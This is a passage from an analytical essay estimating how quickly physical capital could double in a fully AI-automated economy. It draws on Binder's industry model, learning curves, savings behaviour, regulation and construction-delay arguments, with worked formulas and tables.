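The machines' energy supply would also slow their doubling. If they needed stored power at night or electricity from far away, *The AI Industrial Explosion* predicts that the batteries and power lines would keep the doubling time in the range of weeks. If each machine ran on sunlight collected on site, the limit would depend mainly on how thin its solar cells could be, and energy needs alone would not rule out a doubling time of several days.

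At any of these speeds, copying would take well under three months, but this would affect the early doublings only if nanotechnology arrived unusually soon. The self-copying molecular machine that Freitas and Merkle designed is still theoretical.

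## How long the first doubling would take from today's economy

The doubling times calculated so far, from a few months to a little over a year, describe an economy that already makes mostly machinery, metals and buildings. Today's economy makes mostly consumer goods and services, and converting it would take years. *The AI Industrial Explosion* measures the size of the whole economy by its energy output, which it estimates would take four to five years to double after full automation, then about two more years to double again. By that estimate, the first doubling would take at least 16 times as long as three months.

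### Too few machines to make machines

Machinery is about 1% of US output today, compared with 17% in the fastest-growing economy. Robots could staff every existing machine-tool factory, but there would still be too few of those factories.

Suppose an economy has $300 of capital and produces $100 of goods and services a year, $13 of which is buildings and equipment. At that pace, making another $300 of capital would take 23 years, even if nothing wore out. Growth speeds up only as the new factories start to make machines.

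Binder describes this with a simple model. Investors set up an automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at a rate g. It also receives a fraction f of the existing economy's yearly output, Y. Its capital K therefore changes at the rate

dK/dt = gK + fY

If the sector starts from nothing, its capital after t years is

K = (fY/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the automated sector produces as much as the existing economy. If each dollar of yearly output takes k dollars of capital, that happens when K = kY, so

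t = (1/g) · ln(1 + gk/f)

With g at 0.6 per year, k at 3 and f at 13%, the first doubling would take about 4.5 years. The term in brackets is 14.8, and dividing its logarithm, 2.7, by 0.6 gives this figure. The US now puts 13% of GDP into buildings, equipment and housing, which is roughly the most that investors could divert at first. If they diverted only 0.1% of GDP, doubling would take about 12 years.

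An investment 130 times smaller delays the doubling by only eight years, because the automated sector makes up the difference by doubling about seven more times. The sector eventually doubles every 14 months, whatever the size of the initial investment.

The 4.5-year figure is too optimistic in one respect. It is based on constant output from the existing economy, but that economy could not replace its worn-out equipment if investors diverted the full 13%. If they diverted 5%, doubling would take six years.

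However, a k of 3 is probably too high for an automated sector, because that ratio of capital to yearly output describes today's economy, which includes a lot of housing. An automated sector that grows at 0.6 per year produces at least 60 cents of new capital a year for each dollar of capital it has, so it needs at most $1.67 of capital per dollar of yearly output. With that ratio, the first doubling takes 3.6 years instead of 4.5, or about three of the sector's doubling times. By the same reasoning, a sector that doubled every three months would need about nine months to match the existing economy.

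### Converting the economy industry by industry

The full model in *The AI Industrial Explosion* divides the US economy into 71 industries, with no separate automated sector. An imaginary planner decides how much each industry produces and where to add capacity. People keep consuming exactly what they do now, and foreign trade stays at its present level. All remaining output goes into growth, but no industry can produce more than its equipment allows.

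The planner needs a goal, such as making as much electricity or as many shoes as possible, but over a long enough period the choice hardly affects the best plan. According to the turnpike theorem, which economists developed in the 1950s, the planner should first move to the mix of industries that grows fastest, keep that mix for most of the period, and switch to the desired product only near the end. Similarly, a driver on a long journey goes out of the way to join a motorway.

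These are the years that each doubling of energy output takes if new capital starts work immediately.

| Scenario | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, current hours | 4.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Robots at $30,000, current hours | 4.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Robots at $30,000, emergency hours | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

By the third doubling, the economy has almost reached its maximum growth rate, which is one doubling every 1.0 to 1.3 years in this version of the model. The cost of robots again makes little difference, but longer working hours make a large one.

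Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because only a small share of the economy makes them now. Construction takes longer, and energy takes longest, since utilities are already a large industry and power stations need a lot of capital. Binder uses energy as the best single measure because every industry needs it. This choice is cautious because energy is the slowest to expand of the industries that matter most for growth.

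Construction delays lengthen the first doubling considerably. This table combines them with limits on the share of GDP people are willing to invest, assuming emergency hours. Each entry gives the years for the first doubling of energy output, then the additional years for the second.

| Limit on investment | No delay | Half-year average delay | One-year average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4, then 1.4 | 4.1, then 1.9 | 5.6, then 2.2 |
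| 50% of GDP | 2.6, then 1.9 | 4.3, then 2.3 | 5.8, then 2.6 |
| 30% of GDP | 3.8, then 2.8 | 5.3, then 3.2 | 6.7, then more than 3.3 |

Each extra month of delay adds about three months to the first doubling, presumably because capital has to be built in several rounds. New machine shops equip new steelworks, which then supply new power stations. Binder considers an average delay of 0.3 to 0.5 years realistic, and with plausible saving that gives his estimate of four to five years for the first doubling.

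### Reusing what already exists

The United States has roughly $50 trillion of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets, much of it in housing, shops and offices that a fast-growing economy would not need to copy. Robots could convert some of those buildings or scrap them for parts. When Binder lets the planner do this, the first doubling comes at most a few months sooner, even if the planner recovers an unrealistically large share of the value.

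Most existing capital still produces things that people want, so the planner cannot scrap it without lowering living standards. Much of the rest is of little use for industry. A house, for example, contains few parts that would help build a smelter. Asking people to delay buying cars, furniture and other durable goods doesn't help much either, because these make up less than 2% of consumption.

Davidson and Hadshar are more hopeful about existing capital because they expect factories to switch to making robots. In their view, a shortage of factories would slow growth only once there were more robots than the converted plants could make. The two views are compatible because a car plant can switch to robots within a year, which would greatly increase the number of robots, but it cannot switch to generating electricity.

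In Binder's model, the number of robots rises from almost nothing to 20 million in about four years and to hundreds of millions by the eighth year, assuming emergency hours. He checks this against Denain and Rivière's range of 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030, but that range is based on the supply of gearboxes rather than on expected production. Reaching 20 million robots in four years would probably require production well above the 1.5 to 3 million a year that Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable.

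The model also optimistically assumes a planner who knows from the first day which industries to expand. Real investors would have to find out, and Binder accepts that they might take time to start and that the first automated building sites might be slow. He expects investors to compete for the same machine tools, which would make physical goods more expensive at first. But companies may already have built more robots and machinery by the time full automation arrives, which would shorten the conversion.

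### Getting more from human workers first

The 2.4-year result assumes that plants run around the clock from the start, when there would be hardly any robots to staff the extra shifts. People would have to do much of that work, and Binder thinks factories might employ more people during the early boom than they do now.

AI could make those people far more productive. Davidson and Hadshar get their tenfold gain from AI-directed human labour by multiplying three gains, which come to 12, and rounding the result down:

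- a factor of 2 from bringing ordinary workers up to the level of the best
- a factor of 3 from running companies better
- a factor of 2 from office workers moving into manual jobs once AI does their old work

The gain from better workers is estimated from studies of mostly manual jobs. In one study, a worker one standard deviation above average, or better than about 84% of colleagues, produces 1.2 times the average. If output is normally distributed, a worker three standard deviations above average produces 1.6 times the average, or 1.9 times based on another study. Companies two standard deviations above average are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average company. Davidson and Hadshar use two standard deviations for companies instead of three because AI could improve planning quickly but could not replace poor equipment without advanced robots.

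One critic objected that assuming worker output is normally distributed rules out a few workers being many times better than the rest. If such workers exist and AI could teach their methods to everyone, the gain would be much larger than twofold. A defender of the estimate replied that studies usually find normally distributed output, and that very large differences appear mainly in elite knowledge work. The critic answered that most productivity measures could not detect such differences, since nobody on an assembly line, for example, can work faster than the line moves.

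Davidson and Hadshar are inconsistent about this. To estimate what a robot could earn, they cite a study in which a worker one standard deviation above the middle is twice as productive as the median worker, and a worker three standard deviations above is 25 times as productive. Using that study here would change the result completely. But the smaller figures seem more realistic for factory and building work, because machines and materials set much of the pace.

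A more serious problem is that the three gains overlap. Well-run companies are more productive partly because they have better workers, so multiplying the two factors counts some of the gain twice. Readers also doubted that the manual workforce could double. Manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide, and many office workers might prefer living on benefits to taking a factory job.

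Extra workers also produce less when they have to share the same machines. In the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula in economics, output is proportional to labour raised to the power of labour's share of income, roughly 0.6. Twice as many workers, each twice as productive, would then multiply output by 4^0.6, or about 2.3. The 12% gain from better management that Binder uses for manufacturing would bring the increase to about 2.6 times, far short of tenfold.

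Better use of human workers would bring the first doubling forward, but would not bring it near three months. If production of buildings and equipment immediately rose 2.6 times and the automated sector received all of it, the first doubling in the simple model would take about three years instead of 4.5. A tenfold rise would reduce that to about 17 months.

### Whether people would save enough

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews nine arguments against a very large acceleration in economic growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the pace of automation. Some objections of this kind, including one about how much people save, concern how fast the economy would grow once machines could do every job.

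Without a limit on investment, the planner in *The AI Industrial Explosion* invests more than 60% of GDP by the second year and nearly 90% by the fourth. Output grows rapidly during those years while consumption stays at today's level. Binder doubts that any real economy would hold consumption down for so long.

Letting people consume more would delay the first doubling surprisingly little. Without construction delays, it would take up to about 3.2 years instead of 2.4 if consumption starts growing after the first year. Consumption cannot start growing immediately because several industries already sell their entire surplus to consumers and would have to build capacity first.

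Saving more than about 70% of GDP doesn't speed up the first doubling, because the industries that make machinery and buildings cannot expand any faster. Investing only 20% of GDP would lengthen it to nearly six years without construction delays, and probably to more than seven with an average delay of half a year. US private investment is about 18% of GDP, so a doubling within five years would require people to save considerably more than they do now.

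They would have a good reason to, because new factories would earn far higher returns than investments do today. The standard economic model of saving, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey, gives the growth rate that people would choose as

(g − ρ)/η

where g is the maximum growth rate, ρ (rho) measures how impatient people are, and η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. With high values of either, people consume more now and the economy grows more slowly.

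Published estimates of η range from about 1 to 2. In a survey of more than 200 economists, the most common answer was 1 and the average was 1.35. The series' growth rates with saving included, 0.32 to 0.57 per year, match an η of 1.5 and a ρ of about 0.10. At that ρ, an economy with a maximum growth rate of 0.59 per year would double in 1.4 years if η were 1 and in 2.8 years if η were 2.

Fear could affect investment as much as impatience does. People who think that a war or an AI catastrophe might soon wipe out their investments have less reason to save, which raises ρ. At a ρ of 0.30 and an η of 1.5, the same economy would take 3.6 years to double. But fear of a rival could have the opposite effect, because a government in an arms race might force its economy to invest. For this reason, Binder doesn't trust any single model of saving, and the Ramsey figures are best read as illustrations.

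### Who would buy the output

A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would buy a car every other day. The reader argued that companies make things because somebody eventually wants them, so as long as people stay in control, the economy can't grow faster than their desire for more goods.

Another commenter replied that automated factories built on an alien planet could keep multiplying whether or not the local creatures wanted their products. On Earth, the owners might want weapons for an arms race or try to remake the world to suit an ideology or religion, and neither goal has an obvious limit. The first commenter agreed that such projects were possible but considered them special cases, not the normal continuation of today's economy.

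Demand for ordinary goods would be enough to support the first few doublings. According to Binder, giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is more than three doublings.

However, people might not be able to pay for the goods they want. A third commenter pointed out that robots would push down wages while the boom made energy and raw materials more expensive. Interest rates might also soar, leaving people who had lost well-paid jobs unable to refinance their debts. If most income went to the owners of robots, poor people's needs would add little to demand unless governments taxed the owners and redistributed the money.

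Weak consumer demand would be unlikely to slow the first doubling, because most of the extra output in those years would be machinery, steel and power stations bought by other companies that were expanding. Those companies would stop buying if they no longer expected anyone to want the final products, but that is more likely after several doublings than before the first.

### Permits, mines and land

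According to the notes to Moorhouse's interview with Binder, the estimate of roughly annual doubling holds even under heavy regulation. This is fairly convincing for an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Even an average two-year delay for buildings would only lengthen its doubling time to about a year and a half.

Regulation could cause more delay at the start. With no limit on saving, an average delay of one year for all new capital lengthens the first doubling from 2.4 to 5.6 years. Governments would also still be working at human speed, with officials and courts handling many more applications than usual. A refused permit is worse than a slow one because the builder has to find another site.

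Opening a new mine typically takes more than a decade for exploration and feasibility studies, 1.8 years for planning and permits, and 2.6 years for construction and starting production, according to a reader of Davidson and Hadshar's note. Even at a known deposit, a new mine would then take 4.4 years to open, about as long as the whole first doubling, so companies would have to rely mainly on existing mines, scrap and metal that now goes into consumer goods.

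A reply in the same discussion argued, as Binder does about chips, that a small industry can make up for slow construction by starting more projects. If the economy doubles every year and a mine takes three years to build, companies can start eight times as many mines as they currently need. Mining is about 1% of output now and might temporarily need about 8% of investment.

As with chips, this fails at much faster growth rates. If the economy doubled every three months, companies would have to start about 4,000 times as many mines as they needed at the time. Robots working day and night could build mines faster, but AI cannot shorten the legal part of the delay unless governments agree.

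The same reader argued that land would become the limit once labour was cheap, and that its price would rise sharply. A physical shortage of land would slow construction, because factories on worse sites need more roads, cables or pumping. The price rise would not slow it further, since it only transfers money to landowners.

Some critics of explosive-growth models point out that capital (K) keeps growing at a constant rate only if doubling it also doubles output. If output rises by a little less because machines cannot copy land or some other input, growth slows, but gradually. For example, if output rises in proportion to K^0.95 instead of K, each doubling of capital lowers the growth rate by about 3%, so after three doublings the economy is still growing at about 90% of its original rate. Scarce land is therefore a weak objection to fast early growth, though it could eventually stop growth.

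### Jobs that machines cannot yet do

Many economists who expect slow growth also expect machines to leave some work to people. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, make the most detailed argument that these remaining tasks, or weak links, would hold back the whole economy. They model production as a set of tasks that cannot easily replace one another:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

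Here Yᵢ is the output of task i, and σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks. They assume σ is below 1, which makes every task essential.

Suppose there are 20 tasks of equal size and σ is 0.5. The formula becomes Y = 1/(Σ 1/Yᵢ). If the output of each task starts at 1, total output is 1/20. If machines double the output of 19 tasks while the last one stays the same, total output rises to 1/10.5, or 1.9 times its starting level. Even if machines increase the output of those 19 tasks without limit, total output rises at most 20-fold, because the last task holds it back.

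In this example the workers at the last task get no help, but in practice people whose jobs had disappeared could join them. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, even if every task had to grow in step. He thinks engineers would probably have automated the remaining tasks by then.

By the same reasoning, the economy could double once even if people still had to do half of all the work. For it to grow sixteenfold, as it would in a year of three-month doublings, they could do only about 6%. Incomplete automation is therefore a weak objection to the first doubling, but a strong one to very fast growth afterwards. Binder's reply also assumes that displaced workers could learn the remaining jobs. If machines couldn't repair high-voltage equipment, for example, training people to do it would take time, and some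 would never be good at it.

The doubling time also depends on which tasks still need people. Jones and Tonetti study income in the whole economy, including large sectors such as medicine, teaching and childcare, but physical capital can double without these. A shortage of human babysitters could hold back GDP for decades without delaying any steelworks, whereas a shortage of maintenance workers at power stations would slow all production.

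Jones and Tonetti use historical data to test how much weak links matter. They estimate that 87% of the growth in US private-sector productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if companies had automated no new tasks after 1950, so better machines helped mainly by spreading to more kinds of work.

In their simulations of the future, if AI continues the historical pattern of automation, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, a doubling time of 28 years. If the entire economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth accelerates until income becomes infinite in the model around 2060. Real growth would hit physical limits first, but their model does allow an explosion once machines can do the last tasks.

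These dates could easily change. Jones and Tonetti call the paper preliminary, and they used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks companies had automated in the past. In their January 2026 draft, they found that machines had improved at least 5 percentage points a year faster than everything else. In the March version, they found that machines had improved at least 3 points a year faster than workers. The January draft also includes a scenario in which people always keep a few tasks, and growth eventually falls to the slow rate at which human workers improve.

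Other economists' forecasts cover a shorter period. According to Jones and Tonetti, Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade, while Aghion and Bunel changed some of his assumptions and got 0.7 points. Binder objects to forecasts that in effect hold AI's abilities at their 2023 level.

These forecasts are compatible with a first doubling that takes four to five years once the economy is fully automated, because none of them assumes that full automation has happened. *The AI Industrial Explosion* makes this point by describing slow-growth forecasts as predictions about technology instead of economics. That is a fair answer to Acemoglu, but a less complete one to Jones and Tonetti, who explain why the last tasks might take decades to automate even while AI is improving quickly.

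### Whether governments would allow it

People could also block full automation. Voters might want to protect jobs, or governments might not trust AI systems to run power stations and weapons factories.

Binder expects regulation to slow the use of robots but doubts that it could stop it. If one US state banned automated factories, investors would build them in another. If the whole United States held back while China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even an agreement between the two would have to keep every other country from developing or importing the technology, and the reward for breaking the agreement would grow each year.

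This is a stronger argument about the long run than about the first doubling. A country that permits an industrial explosion still needs robots, chips and machine tools to start one, and only a few countries make these in large numbers. If those countries agreed to restrict exports, a willing government elsewhere might need many years to build the missing industries. Even if the agreement eventually failed, it could have delayed growth for longer than the first doubling would have taken.

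Binder also calls the few years that companies might need to adopt the technology a rounding error, because nobody knows whether AI that can do all human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for predicting a calendar date, but a four-year delay would double the time between the end of an intelligence explosion and the first doubling of physical capital.

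## How quickly better technology would shorten the doubling time

Nearly all the doubling times so far assume that production methods stop improving once robots take over. In practice, costs usually fall as an industry grows, and cheaper machines would let capital double faster. If costs fell as quickly as they have across the whole economy, and capital doubled every year at first, the doubling time would reach three months after about three years and 64-fold growth. AI research might shorten those three years to between one and two. But the research would have to lower the cost of buildings and heavy equipment as well as robots, and new factories would have to start work quickly.

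These times count from the point when the economy has a mix of industries suited to growth, after the slow conversion from today's mix.

### Why halving costs doubles the growth rate

Capital that doubles every year pays for itself in about 17 months. If engineers could make the same machines and buildings with half the materials and half the machine time, the payback time would fall to 8.7 months and capital would double every six months. Halving both again would cut the doubling time to three months.

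An economy that started with the best known methods would need less improvement. Binder estimates that capital would double in four to eight months with those methods. To shorten that to three months, costs would have to fall by 25 to 63%, leaving aside construction delays.

### How quickly costs have fallen with experience

In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright noticed that aeroplanes became cheaper by a steady percentage each time the total number ever built doubled. This pattern is an experience curve, or Wright's law:

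c = c₀ (z/z₀)^(−α)

Here c is the cost of one unit, z is cumulative production, and c₀ and z₀ are their starting values. As *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) explains, each doubling of cumulative production reduces the cost by a fraction 1 − 2^(−α). If costs halve every n doublings, α is 1/n. When n is 3, for example, each doubling cuts the cost by 21%.

Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy curve for robots, so they collected figures for other sectors. The last column follows from the formula.

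| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 | 7–50% |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 | 24–50% |
| Energy | 2 to 10 | 7–29% |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 | 13–29% |
| Farming | 2 to 10 | 7–29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 97% |
| Robots, according to the investment firm ARK Invest | 1 | 50% |

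They conclude that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. They treat Moore's law as an outlier, and ARK Invest didn't publish the data behind its figure for robots. Solar panels fall within the range, since their price has halved about once for every 2.2 doublings of installed capacity. According to Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold.

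The figures in the table don't all measure the same thing. Those for the whole economy, Moore's law and farming come from Bloom and colleagues' 2020 study of how much research it takes to keep raising productivity, so they are evidence about research effort, not learning from production.

It is also hard to tell whether production causes costs to fall at all. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) points out that cumulative production usually grows at a fairly steady rate, so a cost that falls with each doubling also falls steadily over time. The price of solar panels halved with every 2.2 doublings of cumulative production, but it also halved about every six years. If the price fell because of time rather than production, building panels faster would not have made them cheaper any sooner.

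*Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) warns that if a learning curve is based only on production, it attributes the gains from research to manufacturing experience. An economy that built more factories without doing more research might therefore improve more slowly than these curves suggest. But an intelligence explosion would increase research far more than production, so costs could fall faster than the curves suggest.

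### From a one-year to a three-month doubling time

Suppose the growth rate doubles every n doublings of capital. If K is the capital stock relative to its starting size and g₀ is the initial growth rate, then

g = g₀K^(1/n)

Because capital grows at the rate dK/dt = gK, the time it takes for the growth rate to rise from g₀ to g is

t = (n/g₀)(1 − g₀/g)

If capital initially doubles every year, its growth rate g₀ is 0.693 per year. A three-month doubling time requires a growth rate four times as high. The formula gives the time to reach that rate as t = (n/0.693) × 3/4, or about 1.08n years, during which capital grows by a factor of 4ⁿ.

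| Doublings of capital needed to double the growth rate | Starting from a one-year doubling time | Starting from a six-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 years, 4-fold growth | 4 months, 2-fold growth |
| 3 | 3.2 years, 64-fold growth | 1.1 years, 8-fold growth |
| 5 | 5.4 years, about 1,000-fold growth | 1.8 years, 32-fold growth |

Starting with a doubling time of six months instead of a year cuts the wait for a three-month doubling time by two-thirds, whatever the value of n, because growth accelerates along the way. If n is 3 and capital doubles every year at first, the first three doublings take 2.2 years and the next three take 1.1.

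At the slow end of the range, the economy could run into other limits first. Oil would run short after one or two doublings, and Binder's estimate of the cost of poorer ores covers tenfold growth, not a thousandfold expansion.

The formula also assumes that each doubling of capital doubles cumulative production. This is roughly true of metals, since most of the metal ever mined is still in use. It is less true of vehicles and computers, because people have scrapped a large share of those ever made, so doubling the number in use would less than double cumulative production.

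Manufacturers would gain experience much sooner with humanoid robots. By Counterpoint's count, companies had built fewer than 60,000 by September 2026, so a 64-fold increase in cumulative production would take fewer than 4 million robots. Robots could therefore become much cheaper before the economy's total capital had doubled once. But they would make up only 1.4% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, so cheaper robots would barely affect the growth rate.

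### Which costs would have to fall

Davidson and Hadshar warn that growth could stall if some type of capital becomes cheaper more slowly than the rest and has no good substitute. The obvious candidate is buildings and other structures, which make up about half of the capital that industries need. Choi and Lee found that structures have become more expensive in rich countries. If structures never became cheaper, even free equipment would only halve the total cost of capital. That could shorten a one-year doubling time to six months, but not to three.

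Experience curves are also a weak guide because they measure cost in money, and much of the past saving was in wages, which would hardly matter once robots did the work. Binder calculates that the shift from workers to machinery between 1947 and 2017 more than halved the US economy's maximum growth rate. Repeating the same kind of progress ten times as fast would not shorten the doubling time.

Jones and Tonetti's finding that machines improved faster than everything else seems to contradict this. Both could be right if companies used better machines mainly to replace workers. A plant could then need more machinery per tonne of output even though each machine did more.

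*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* cites a 2018 study by Doraszelski and Jaumandreu as the closest evidence on which inputs new technology saves. The study suggests that about half of the gains came from saving labour alone and half from saving every input equally. If only the second half lowered the cost of capital, that cost would halve every six doublings of the economy instead of every three. Starting from a one-year doubling time, the economy would then take about 6.5 years to reach a three-month doubling time, and would grow about 4,000-fold in that period.

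That is probably too pessimistic about future research. When labour is cheap and capital can double in a year, the most profitable inventions are those that save machinery and building time. Researchers have had much less reason to look for these inventions until now, so some may be easy to find.

### Whether one company could outgrow the world

Davidson considers a much faster expansion at the end of Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He imagines that a company with a monopoly on the most advanced AI acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and then has nine months before its rivals catch up. The rest of the world owns about $400 trillion of productive capital, so to own more than that, the company would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion after nine doublings. Davidson calls the nine-month period generous and thinks capital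 probably won't double this fast immediately after AGI, because he expects the first doublings to take about a year.

A reader replied that growth could start more slowly if it accelerated. If the growth rate doubled every three doublings, it would be eight times as high after nine doublings. The formula then becomes 0.75 = (3/g₀)(1 − 1/8), which gives an initial growth rate of 3.5 per year, or a doubling time of 2.4 months, still under three months. By the end, capital would be doubling every nine days, less time than precast concrete takes to cure.

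The reader also asked why the speed just after AGI should matter, when AI would keep improving. Davidson replied that he had assumed technology depends on how much each side builds. If the rest of the world got AGI while it still owned more capital than the company, the next doubling of its capital would give it more manufacturing experience than the company had ever had. It would then have both more capital and better technology, so the company could never overtake it.

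Davidson came to doubt this assumption because a company with much smarter AI might learn more from each machine it built. The company would also build through many small doublings what the rest of the world would build in a single round, so it could apply the lessons of each doubling to the next. He therefore edited the post to say that the relevant AI is the kind that exists after the software intelligence explosion, when AI systems improve rapidly by rewriting their own software. He now finds doubling times of a few months shortly after AGI more plausible than he did before, but he would still bet against the company.

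In the version he finds most plausible, the company has a six-month lead, $250 billion of capital and an initial doubling time of about a month. Reaching $400 trillion would take 10.6 doublings. At a steady monthly pace, that would take almost 11 months, longer than the lead. If the growth rate doubled every three doublings, it would take about four months. The company's success would therefore depend on costs continuing to fall throughout a 1,600-fold expansion lasting only a few months.

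### How much faster AI could improve technology

A similar disagreement arose in the comments on Davidson and Hadshar's note. One reader argued that superintelligent AI should need fewer doublings to halve costs, because it would learn more from each experiment and need less hands-on experience. Davidson suggested that AI might learn ten times as much from each robot built, but he expected this to be a one-time gain, after which costs would follow the usual curve.

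Even a one-time gain could shorten the doubling time considerably. If n is 3, ten times as much experience cuts costs by a factor of 10^(1/3), or about 2.2. The doubling time would fall from a year to 5.6 months, and reaching three months would take another 11 months instead of 3.2 years. The gain would come gradually, since AI has to build machines before it can learn from them. If AI learned ten times as much only from new machines, the doubling time would take about 15 months to fall from a year to three months, and capital would grow sevenfold in that period.

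The reader thought a lasting difference in learning speed was possible, since modern engineers can calculate the strength of a rope bridge and build one that works on the first try, while ancient builders might have needed a thousand failures. Davidson replied that less capable designers might instead stop improving sooner, and that if AI kept learning at a faster rate, its advantage over people would grow without limit. But he accepted that new ways of organising research could give AI a one-time advantage as large as 10,000 to 1.

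By the same formula, a 10,000-fold learning advantage would cut costs by a factor of about 22 and, if construction were instant, shorten the doubling time to under three weeks. Nobody has measured how much more a superintelligent system would learn from a machine, so the formula can give almost any doubling time, depending on the advantage assumed.

Estimating the pace from growth in research effort is less arbitrary. Forethought's "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" projects that AI research effort will grow between 5-fold and 25-fold a year in the decade after it matches human research effort. If halving costs takes three doublings of research effort, as in Bloom and colleagues' figure for the whole economy, halving them twice requires a 64-fold increase. This would take 2.6 years at 5-fold annual growth and 1.3 years at 25-fold.

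These figures treat research as pure thought. In his exchange about the company, Davidson sketched a formula that also includes physical production:

g_A = (KᵃCᵇ)^λ A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology and g_A its growth rate. K is physical production and C is the thinking devoted to research. The weights a and b add up to 1, and β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. λ adjusts for the difference between doing research all at once and doing it step by step.

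Suppose production and research effort contribute equally to lowering costs, and costs halve when both have grown eightfold. By a rough calculation, the economy's doubling time would fall from one year to three months in 2.8 years if research effort grew 5-fold a year, and in 1.8 years if it grew 25-fold a year. Capital would grow 13-fold in the faster case, compared with 64-fold if research only kept pace with production. The faster research growth saves only a year because physical production still grows more slowly.

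Better designs could also arrive before companies had built many robots. Forethought argues that AI would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. An industrial explosion that began several years into that period would start with better technology than today's. Binder expects that within a few doublings, AI minds would outnumber human ones so heavily that the technology they developed would transform production long before demand or minerals ran short.

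### What physical experiments would still take

Some research cannot go faster just because AI thinks faster. To test a new furnace lining, for example, engineers have to build it, heat it and see whether it cracks. The Forethought paper acknowledges that tests often have to be done in sequence and that laboratories and pilot plants could become scarce. It argues that AI could still make rapid progress by reusing old data, running simulations and putting an enormous amount of thought into choosing each experiment. People under AI direction, and later robots, could also run many more experiments in parallel.

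The paper adds that average progress doesn't depend on the slowest field, so rapid advances in mathematics or computer science could make up for slow ones elsewhere. This argument is reasonable for technology in general but weak for factories, because advances in mathematics can't replace a better way to smelt aluminium, and an economy that lacks one essential material can't use its surplus of others. To allow for physical experiments, the paper raises its estimate of the increase in research effort needed for a century of progress in a decade from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. It presents this as a cautious assumption and doesn't derive it from data on how long experiments take.

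Durability testing may be less of an obstacle than it looks, because making a machine last longer adds little value in a fast-growing economy. If capital doubled every three months, a machine that failed after a year would be worth only about 6% less than one that lasted forever. Engineers could sell a design after a few months of testing, whereas today they might want years of evidence. They would still need to rule out early failures, especially in power stations and chemical plants, where a fault could destroy much more than one machine.

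Existing factories would also limit how quickly a better design could spread. A new type of machine tool doesn't raise output until someone builds it and starts using it. But fast growth reduces this problem, because half of all capital is less than a year old when the stock doubles every year. Companies could mostly leave old plants alone and use the new designs in the next ones, so the delay would come from building those plants.

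### Why growth cannot run away unless construction gets faster

The formula for accelerating growth eventually predicts an infinite capital stock, which is impossible. If n is 3 and the doubling time starts at one year, the stock becomes infinite after 4.3 years, only 13 months after the doubling time reaches three months. Materials and energy would run out long before that.

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains the error in terms of the generation time, the time a feedback loop takes to complete one cycle. The paper is about AI systems that design better AI systems, but its mathematics applies to any loop with a delay. For factories, the generation time runs from committing materials to a new factory until that factory makes parts for the next one.

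Suppose cycle number i takes a time Tᵢ and adds an amount ΔAᵢ. According to the paper's theorem, growth reaches infinity by a finite date only if two conditions hold:

- the sum of all the times Tᵢ is finite
- the sum of all the additions ΔAᵢ is infinite

If the first cycle takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years. But if no cycle can take less than three months, at most four fit into a year, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still accelerate, but it can't become infinite by any particular date, however much the machines improve. The usual equations don't include this limit because in them every improvement takes effect immediately.

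The theorem doesn't rule out a three-month doubling time, even for factories that take longer than three months to build. If capital grows m-fold in each cycle of length T, the doubling time is

D = T / log₂ m

For capital to double every three months, it has to double in each cycle if a cycle takes three months, grow fourfold if it takes six months, and grow sixteenfold if it takes a year. Slow construction therefore requires each generation of factories to produce much more.

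This makes a three-month doubling time harder to reach. In the one-industry model of construction delays, Binder's results for today's methods imply an average lag of 2.6 months. If that lag never shrank, going from a one-year to a three-month doubling time would require the cost of making machines to fall by a factor of 6.3 rather than four. The table repeats the earlier calculation on that basis, as a rough estimate.

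| Doublings of capital needed to halve costs | Starting from a one-year doubling time | Starting from a six-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 years, 6-fold growth | 6 months, 3-fold growth |
| 3 | 4.1 years, 250-fold growth | 1.5 years, 20-fold growth |
| 5 | 6.9 years, 10,000-fold growth | 2.6 years, 140-fold growth |

The delay adds less than a year to the middle case, but capital has to grow about four times as much as before. Cheaper designs might also be quicker to build, which would bring the results closer to those without a delay.

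Improvements have different generation times. In its paper on these dynamics in AI development, Forethought contrasts the software that organises an AI system's work, which the system might redesign in seconds, with a successor to EUV lithography, which could take decades. Forethought expects the improvements with the shortest generation times to run out quickly if everything else stays the same. Factories would probably follow a similar pattern. AI could send better control software to every robot in a day, but a new machine tool might take months to design and produce, and a new smelting process would take longer. The first gains could therefore come very fast but be a poor guide to how quickly later ones would follow.

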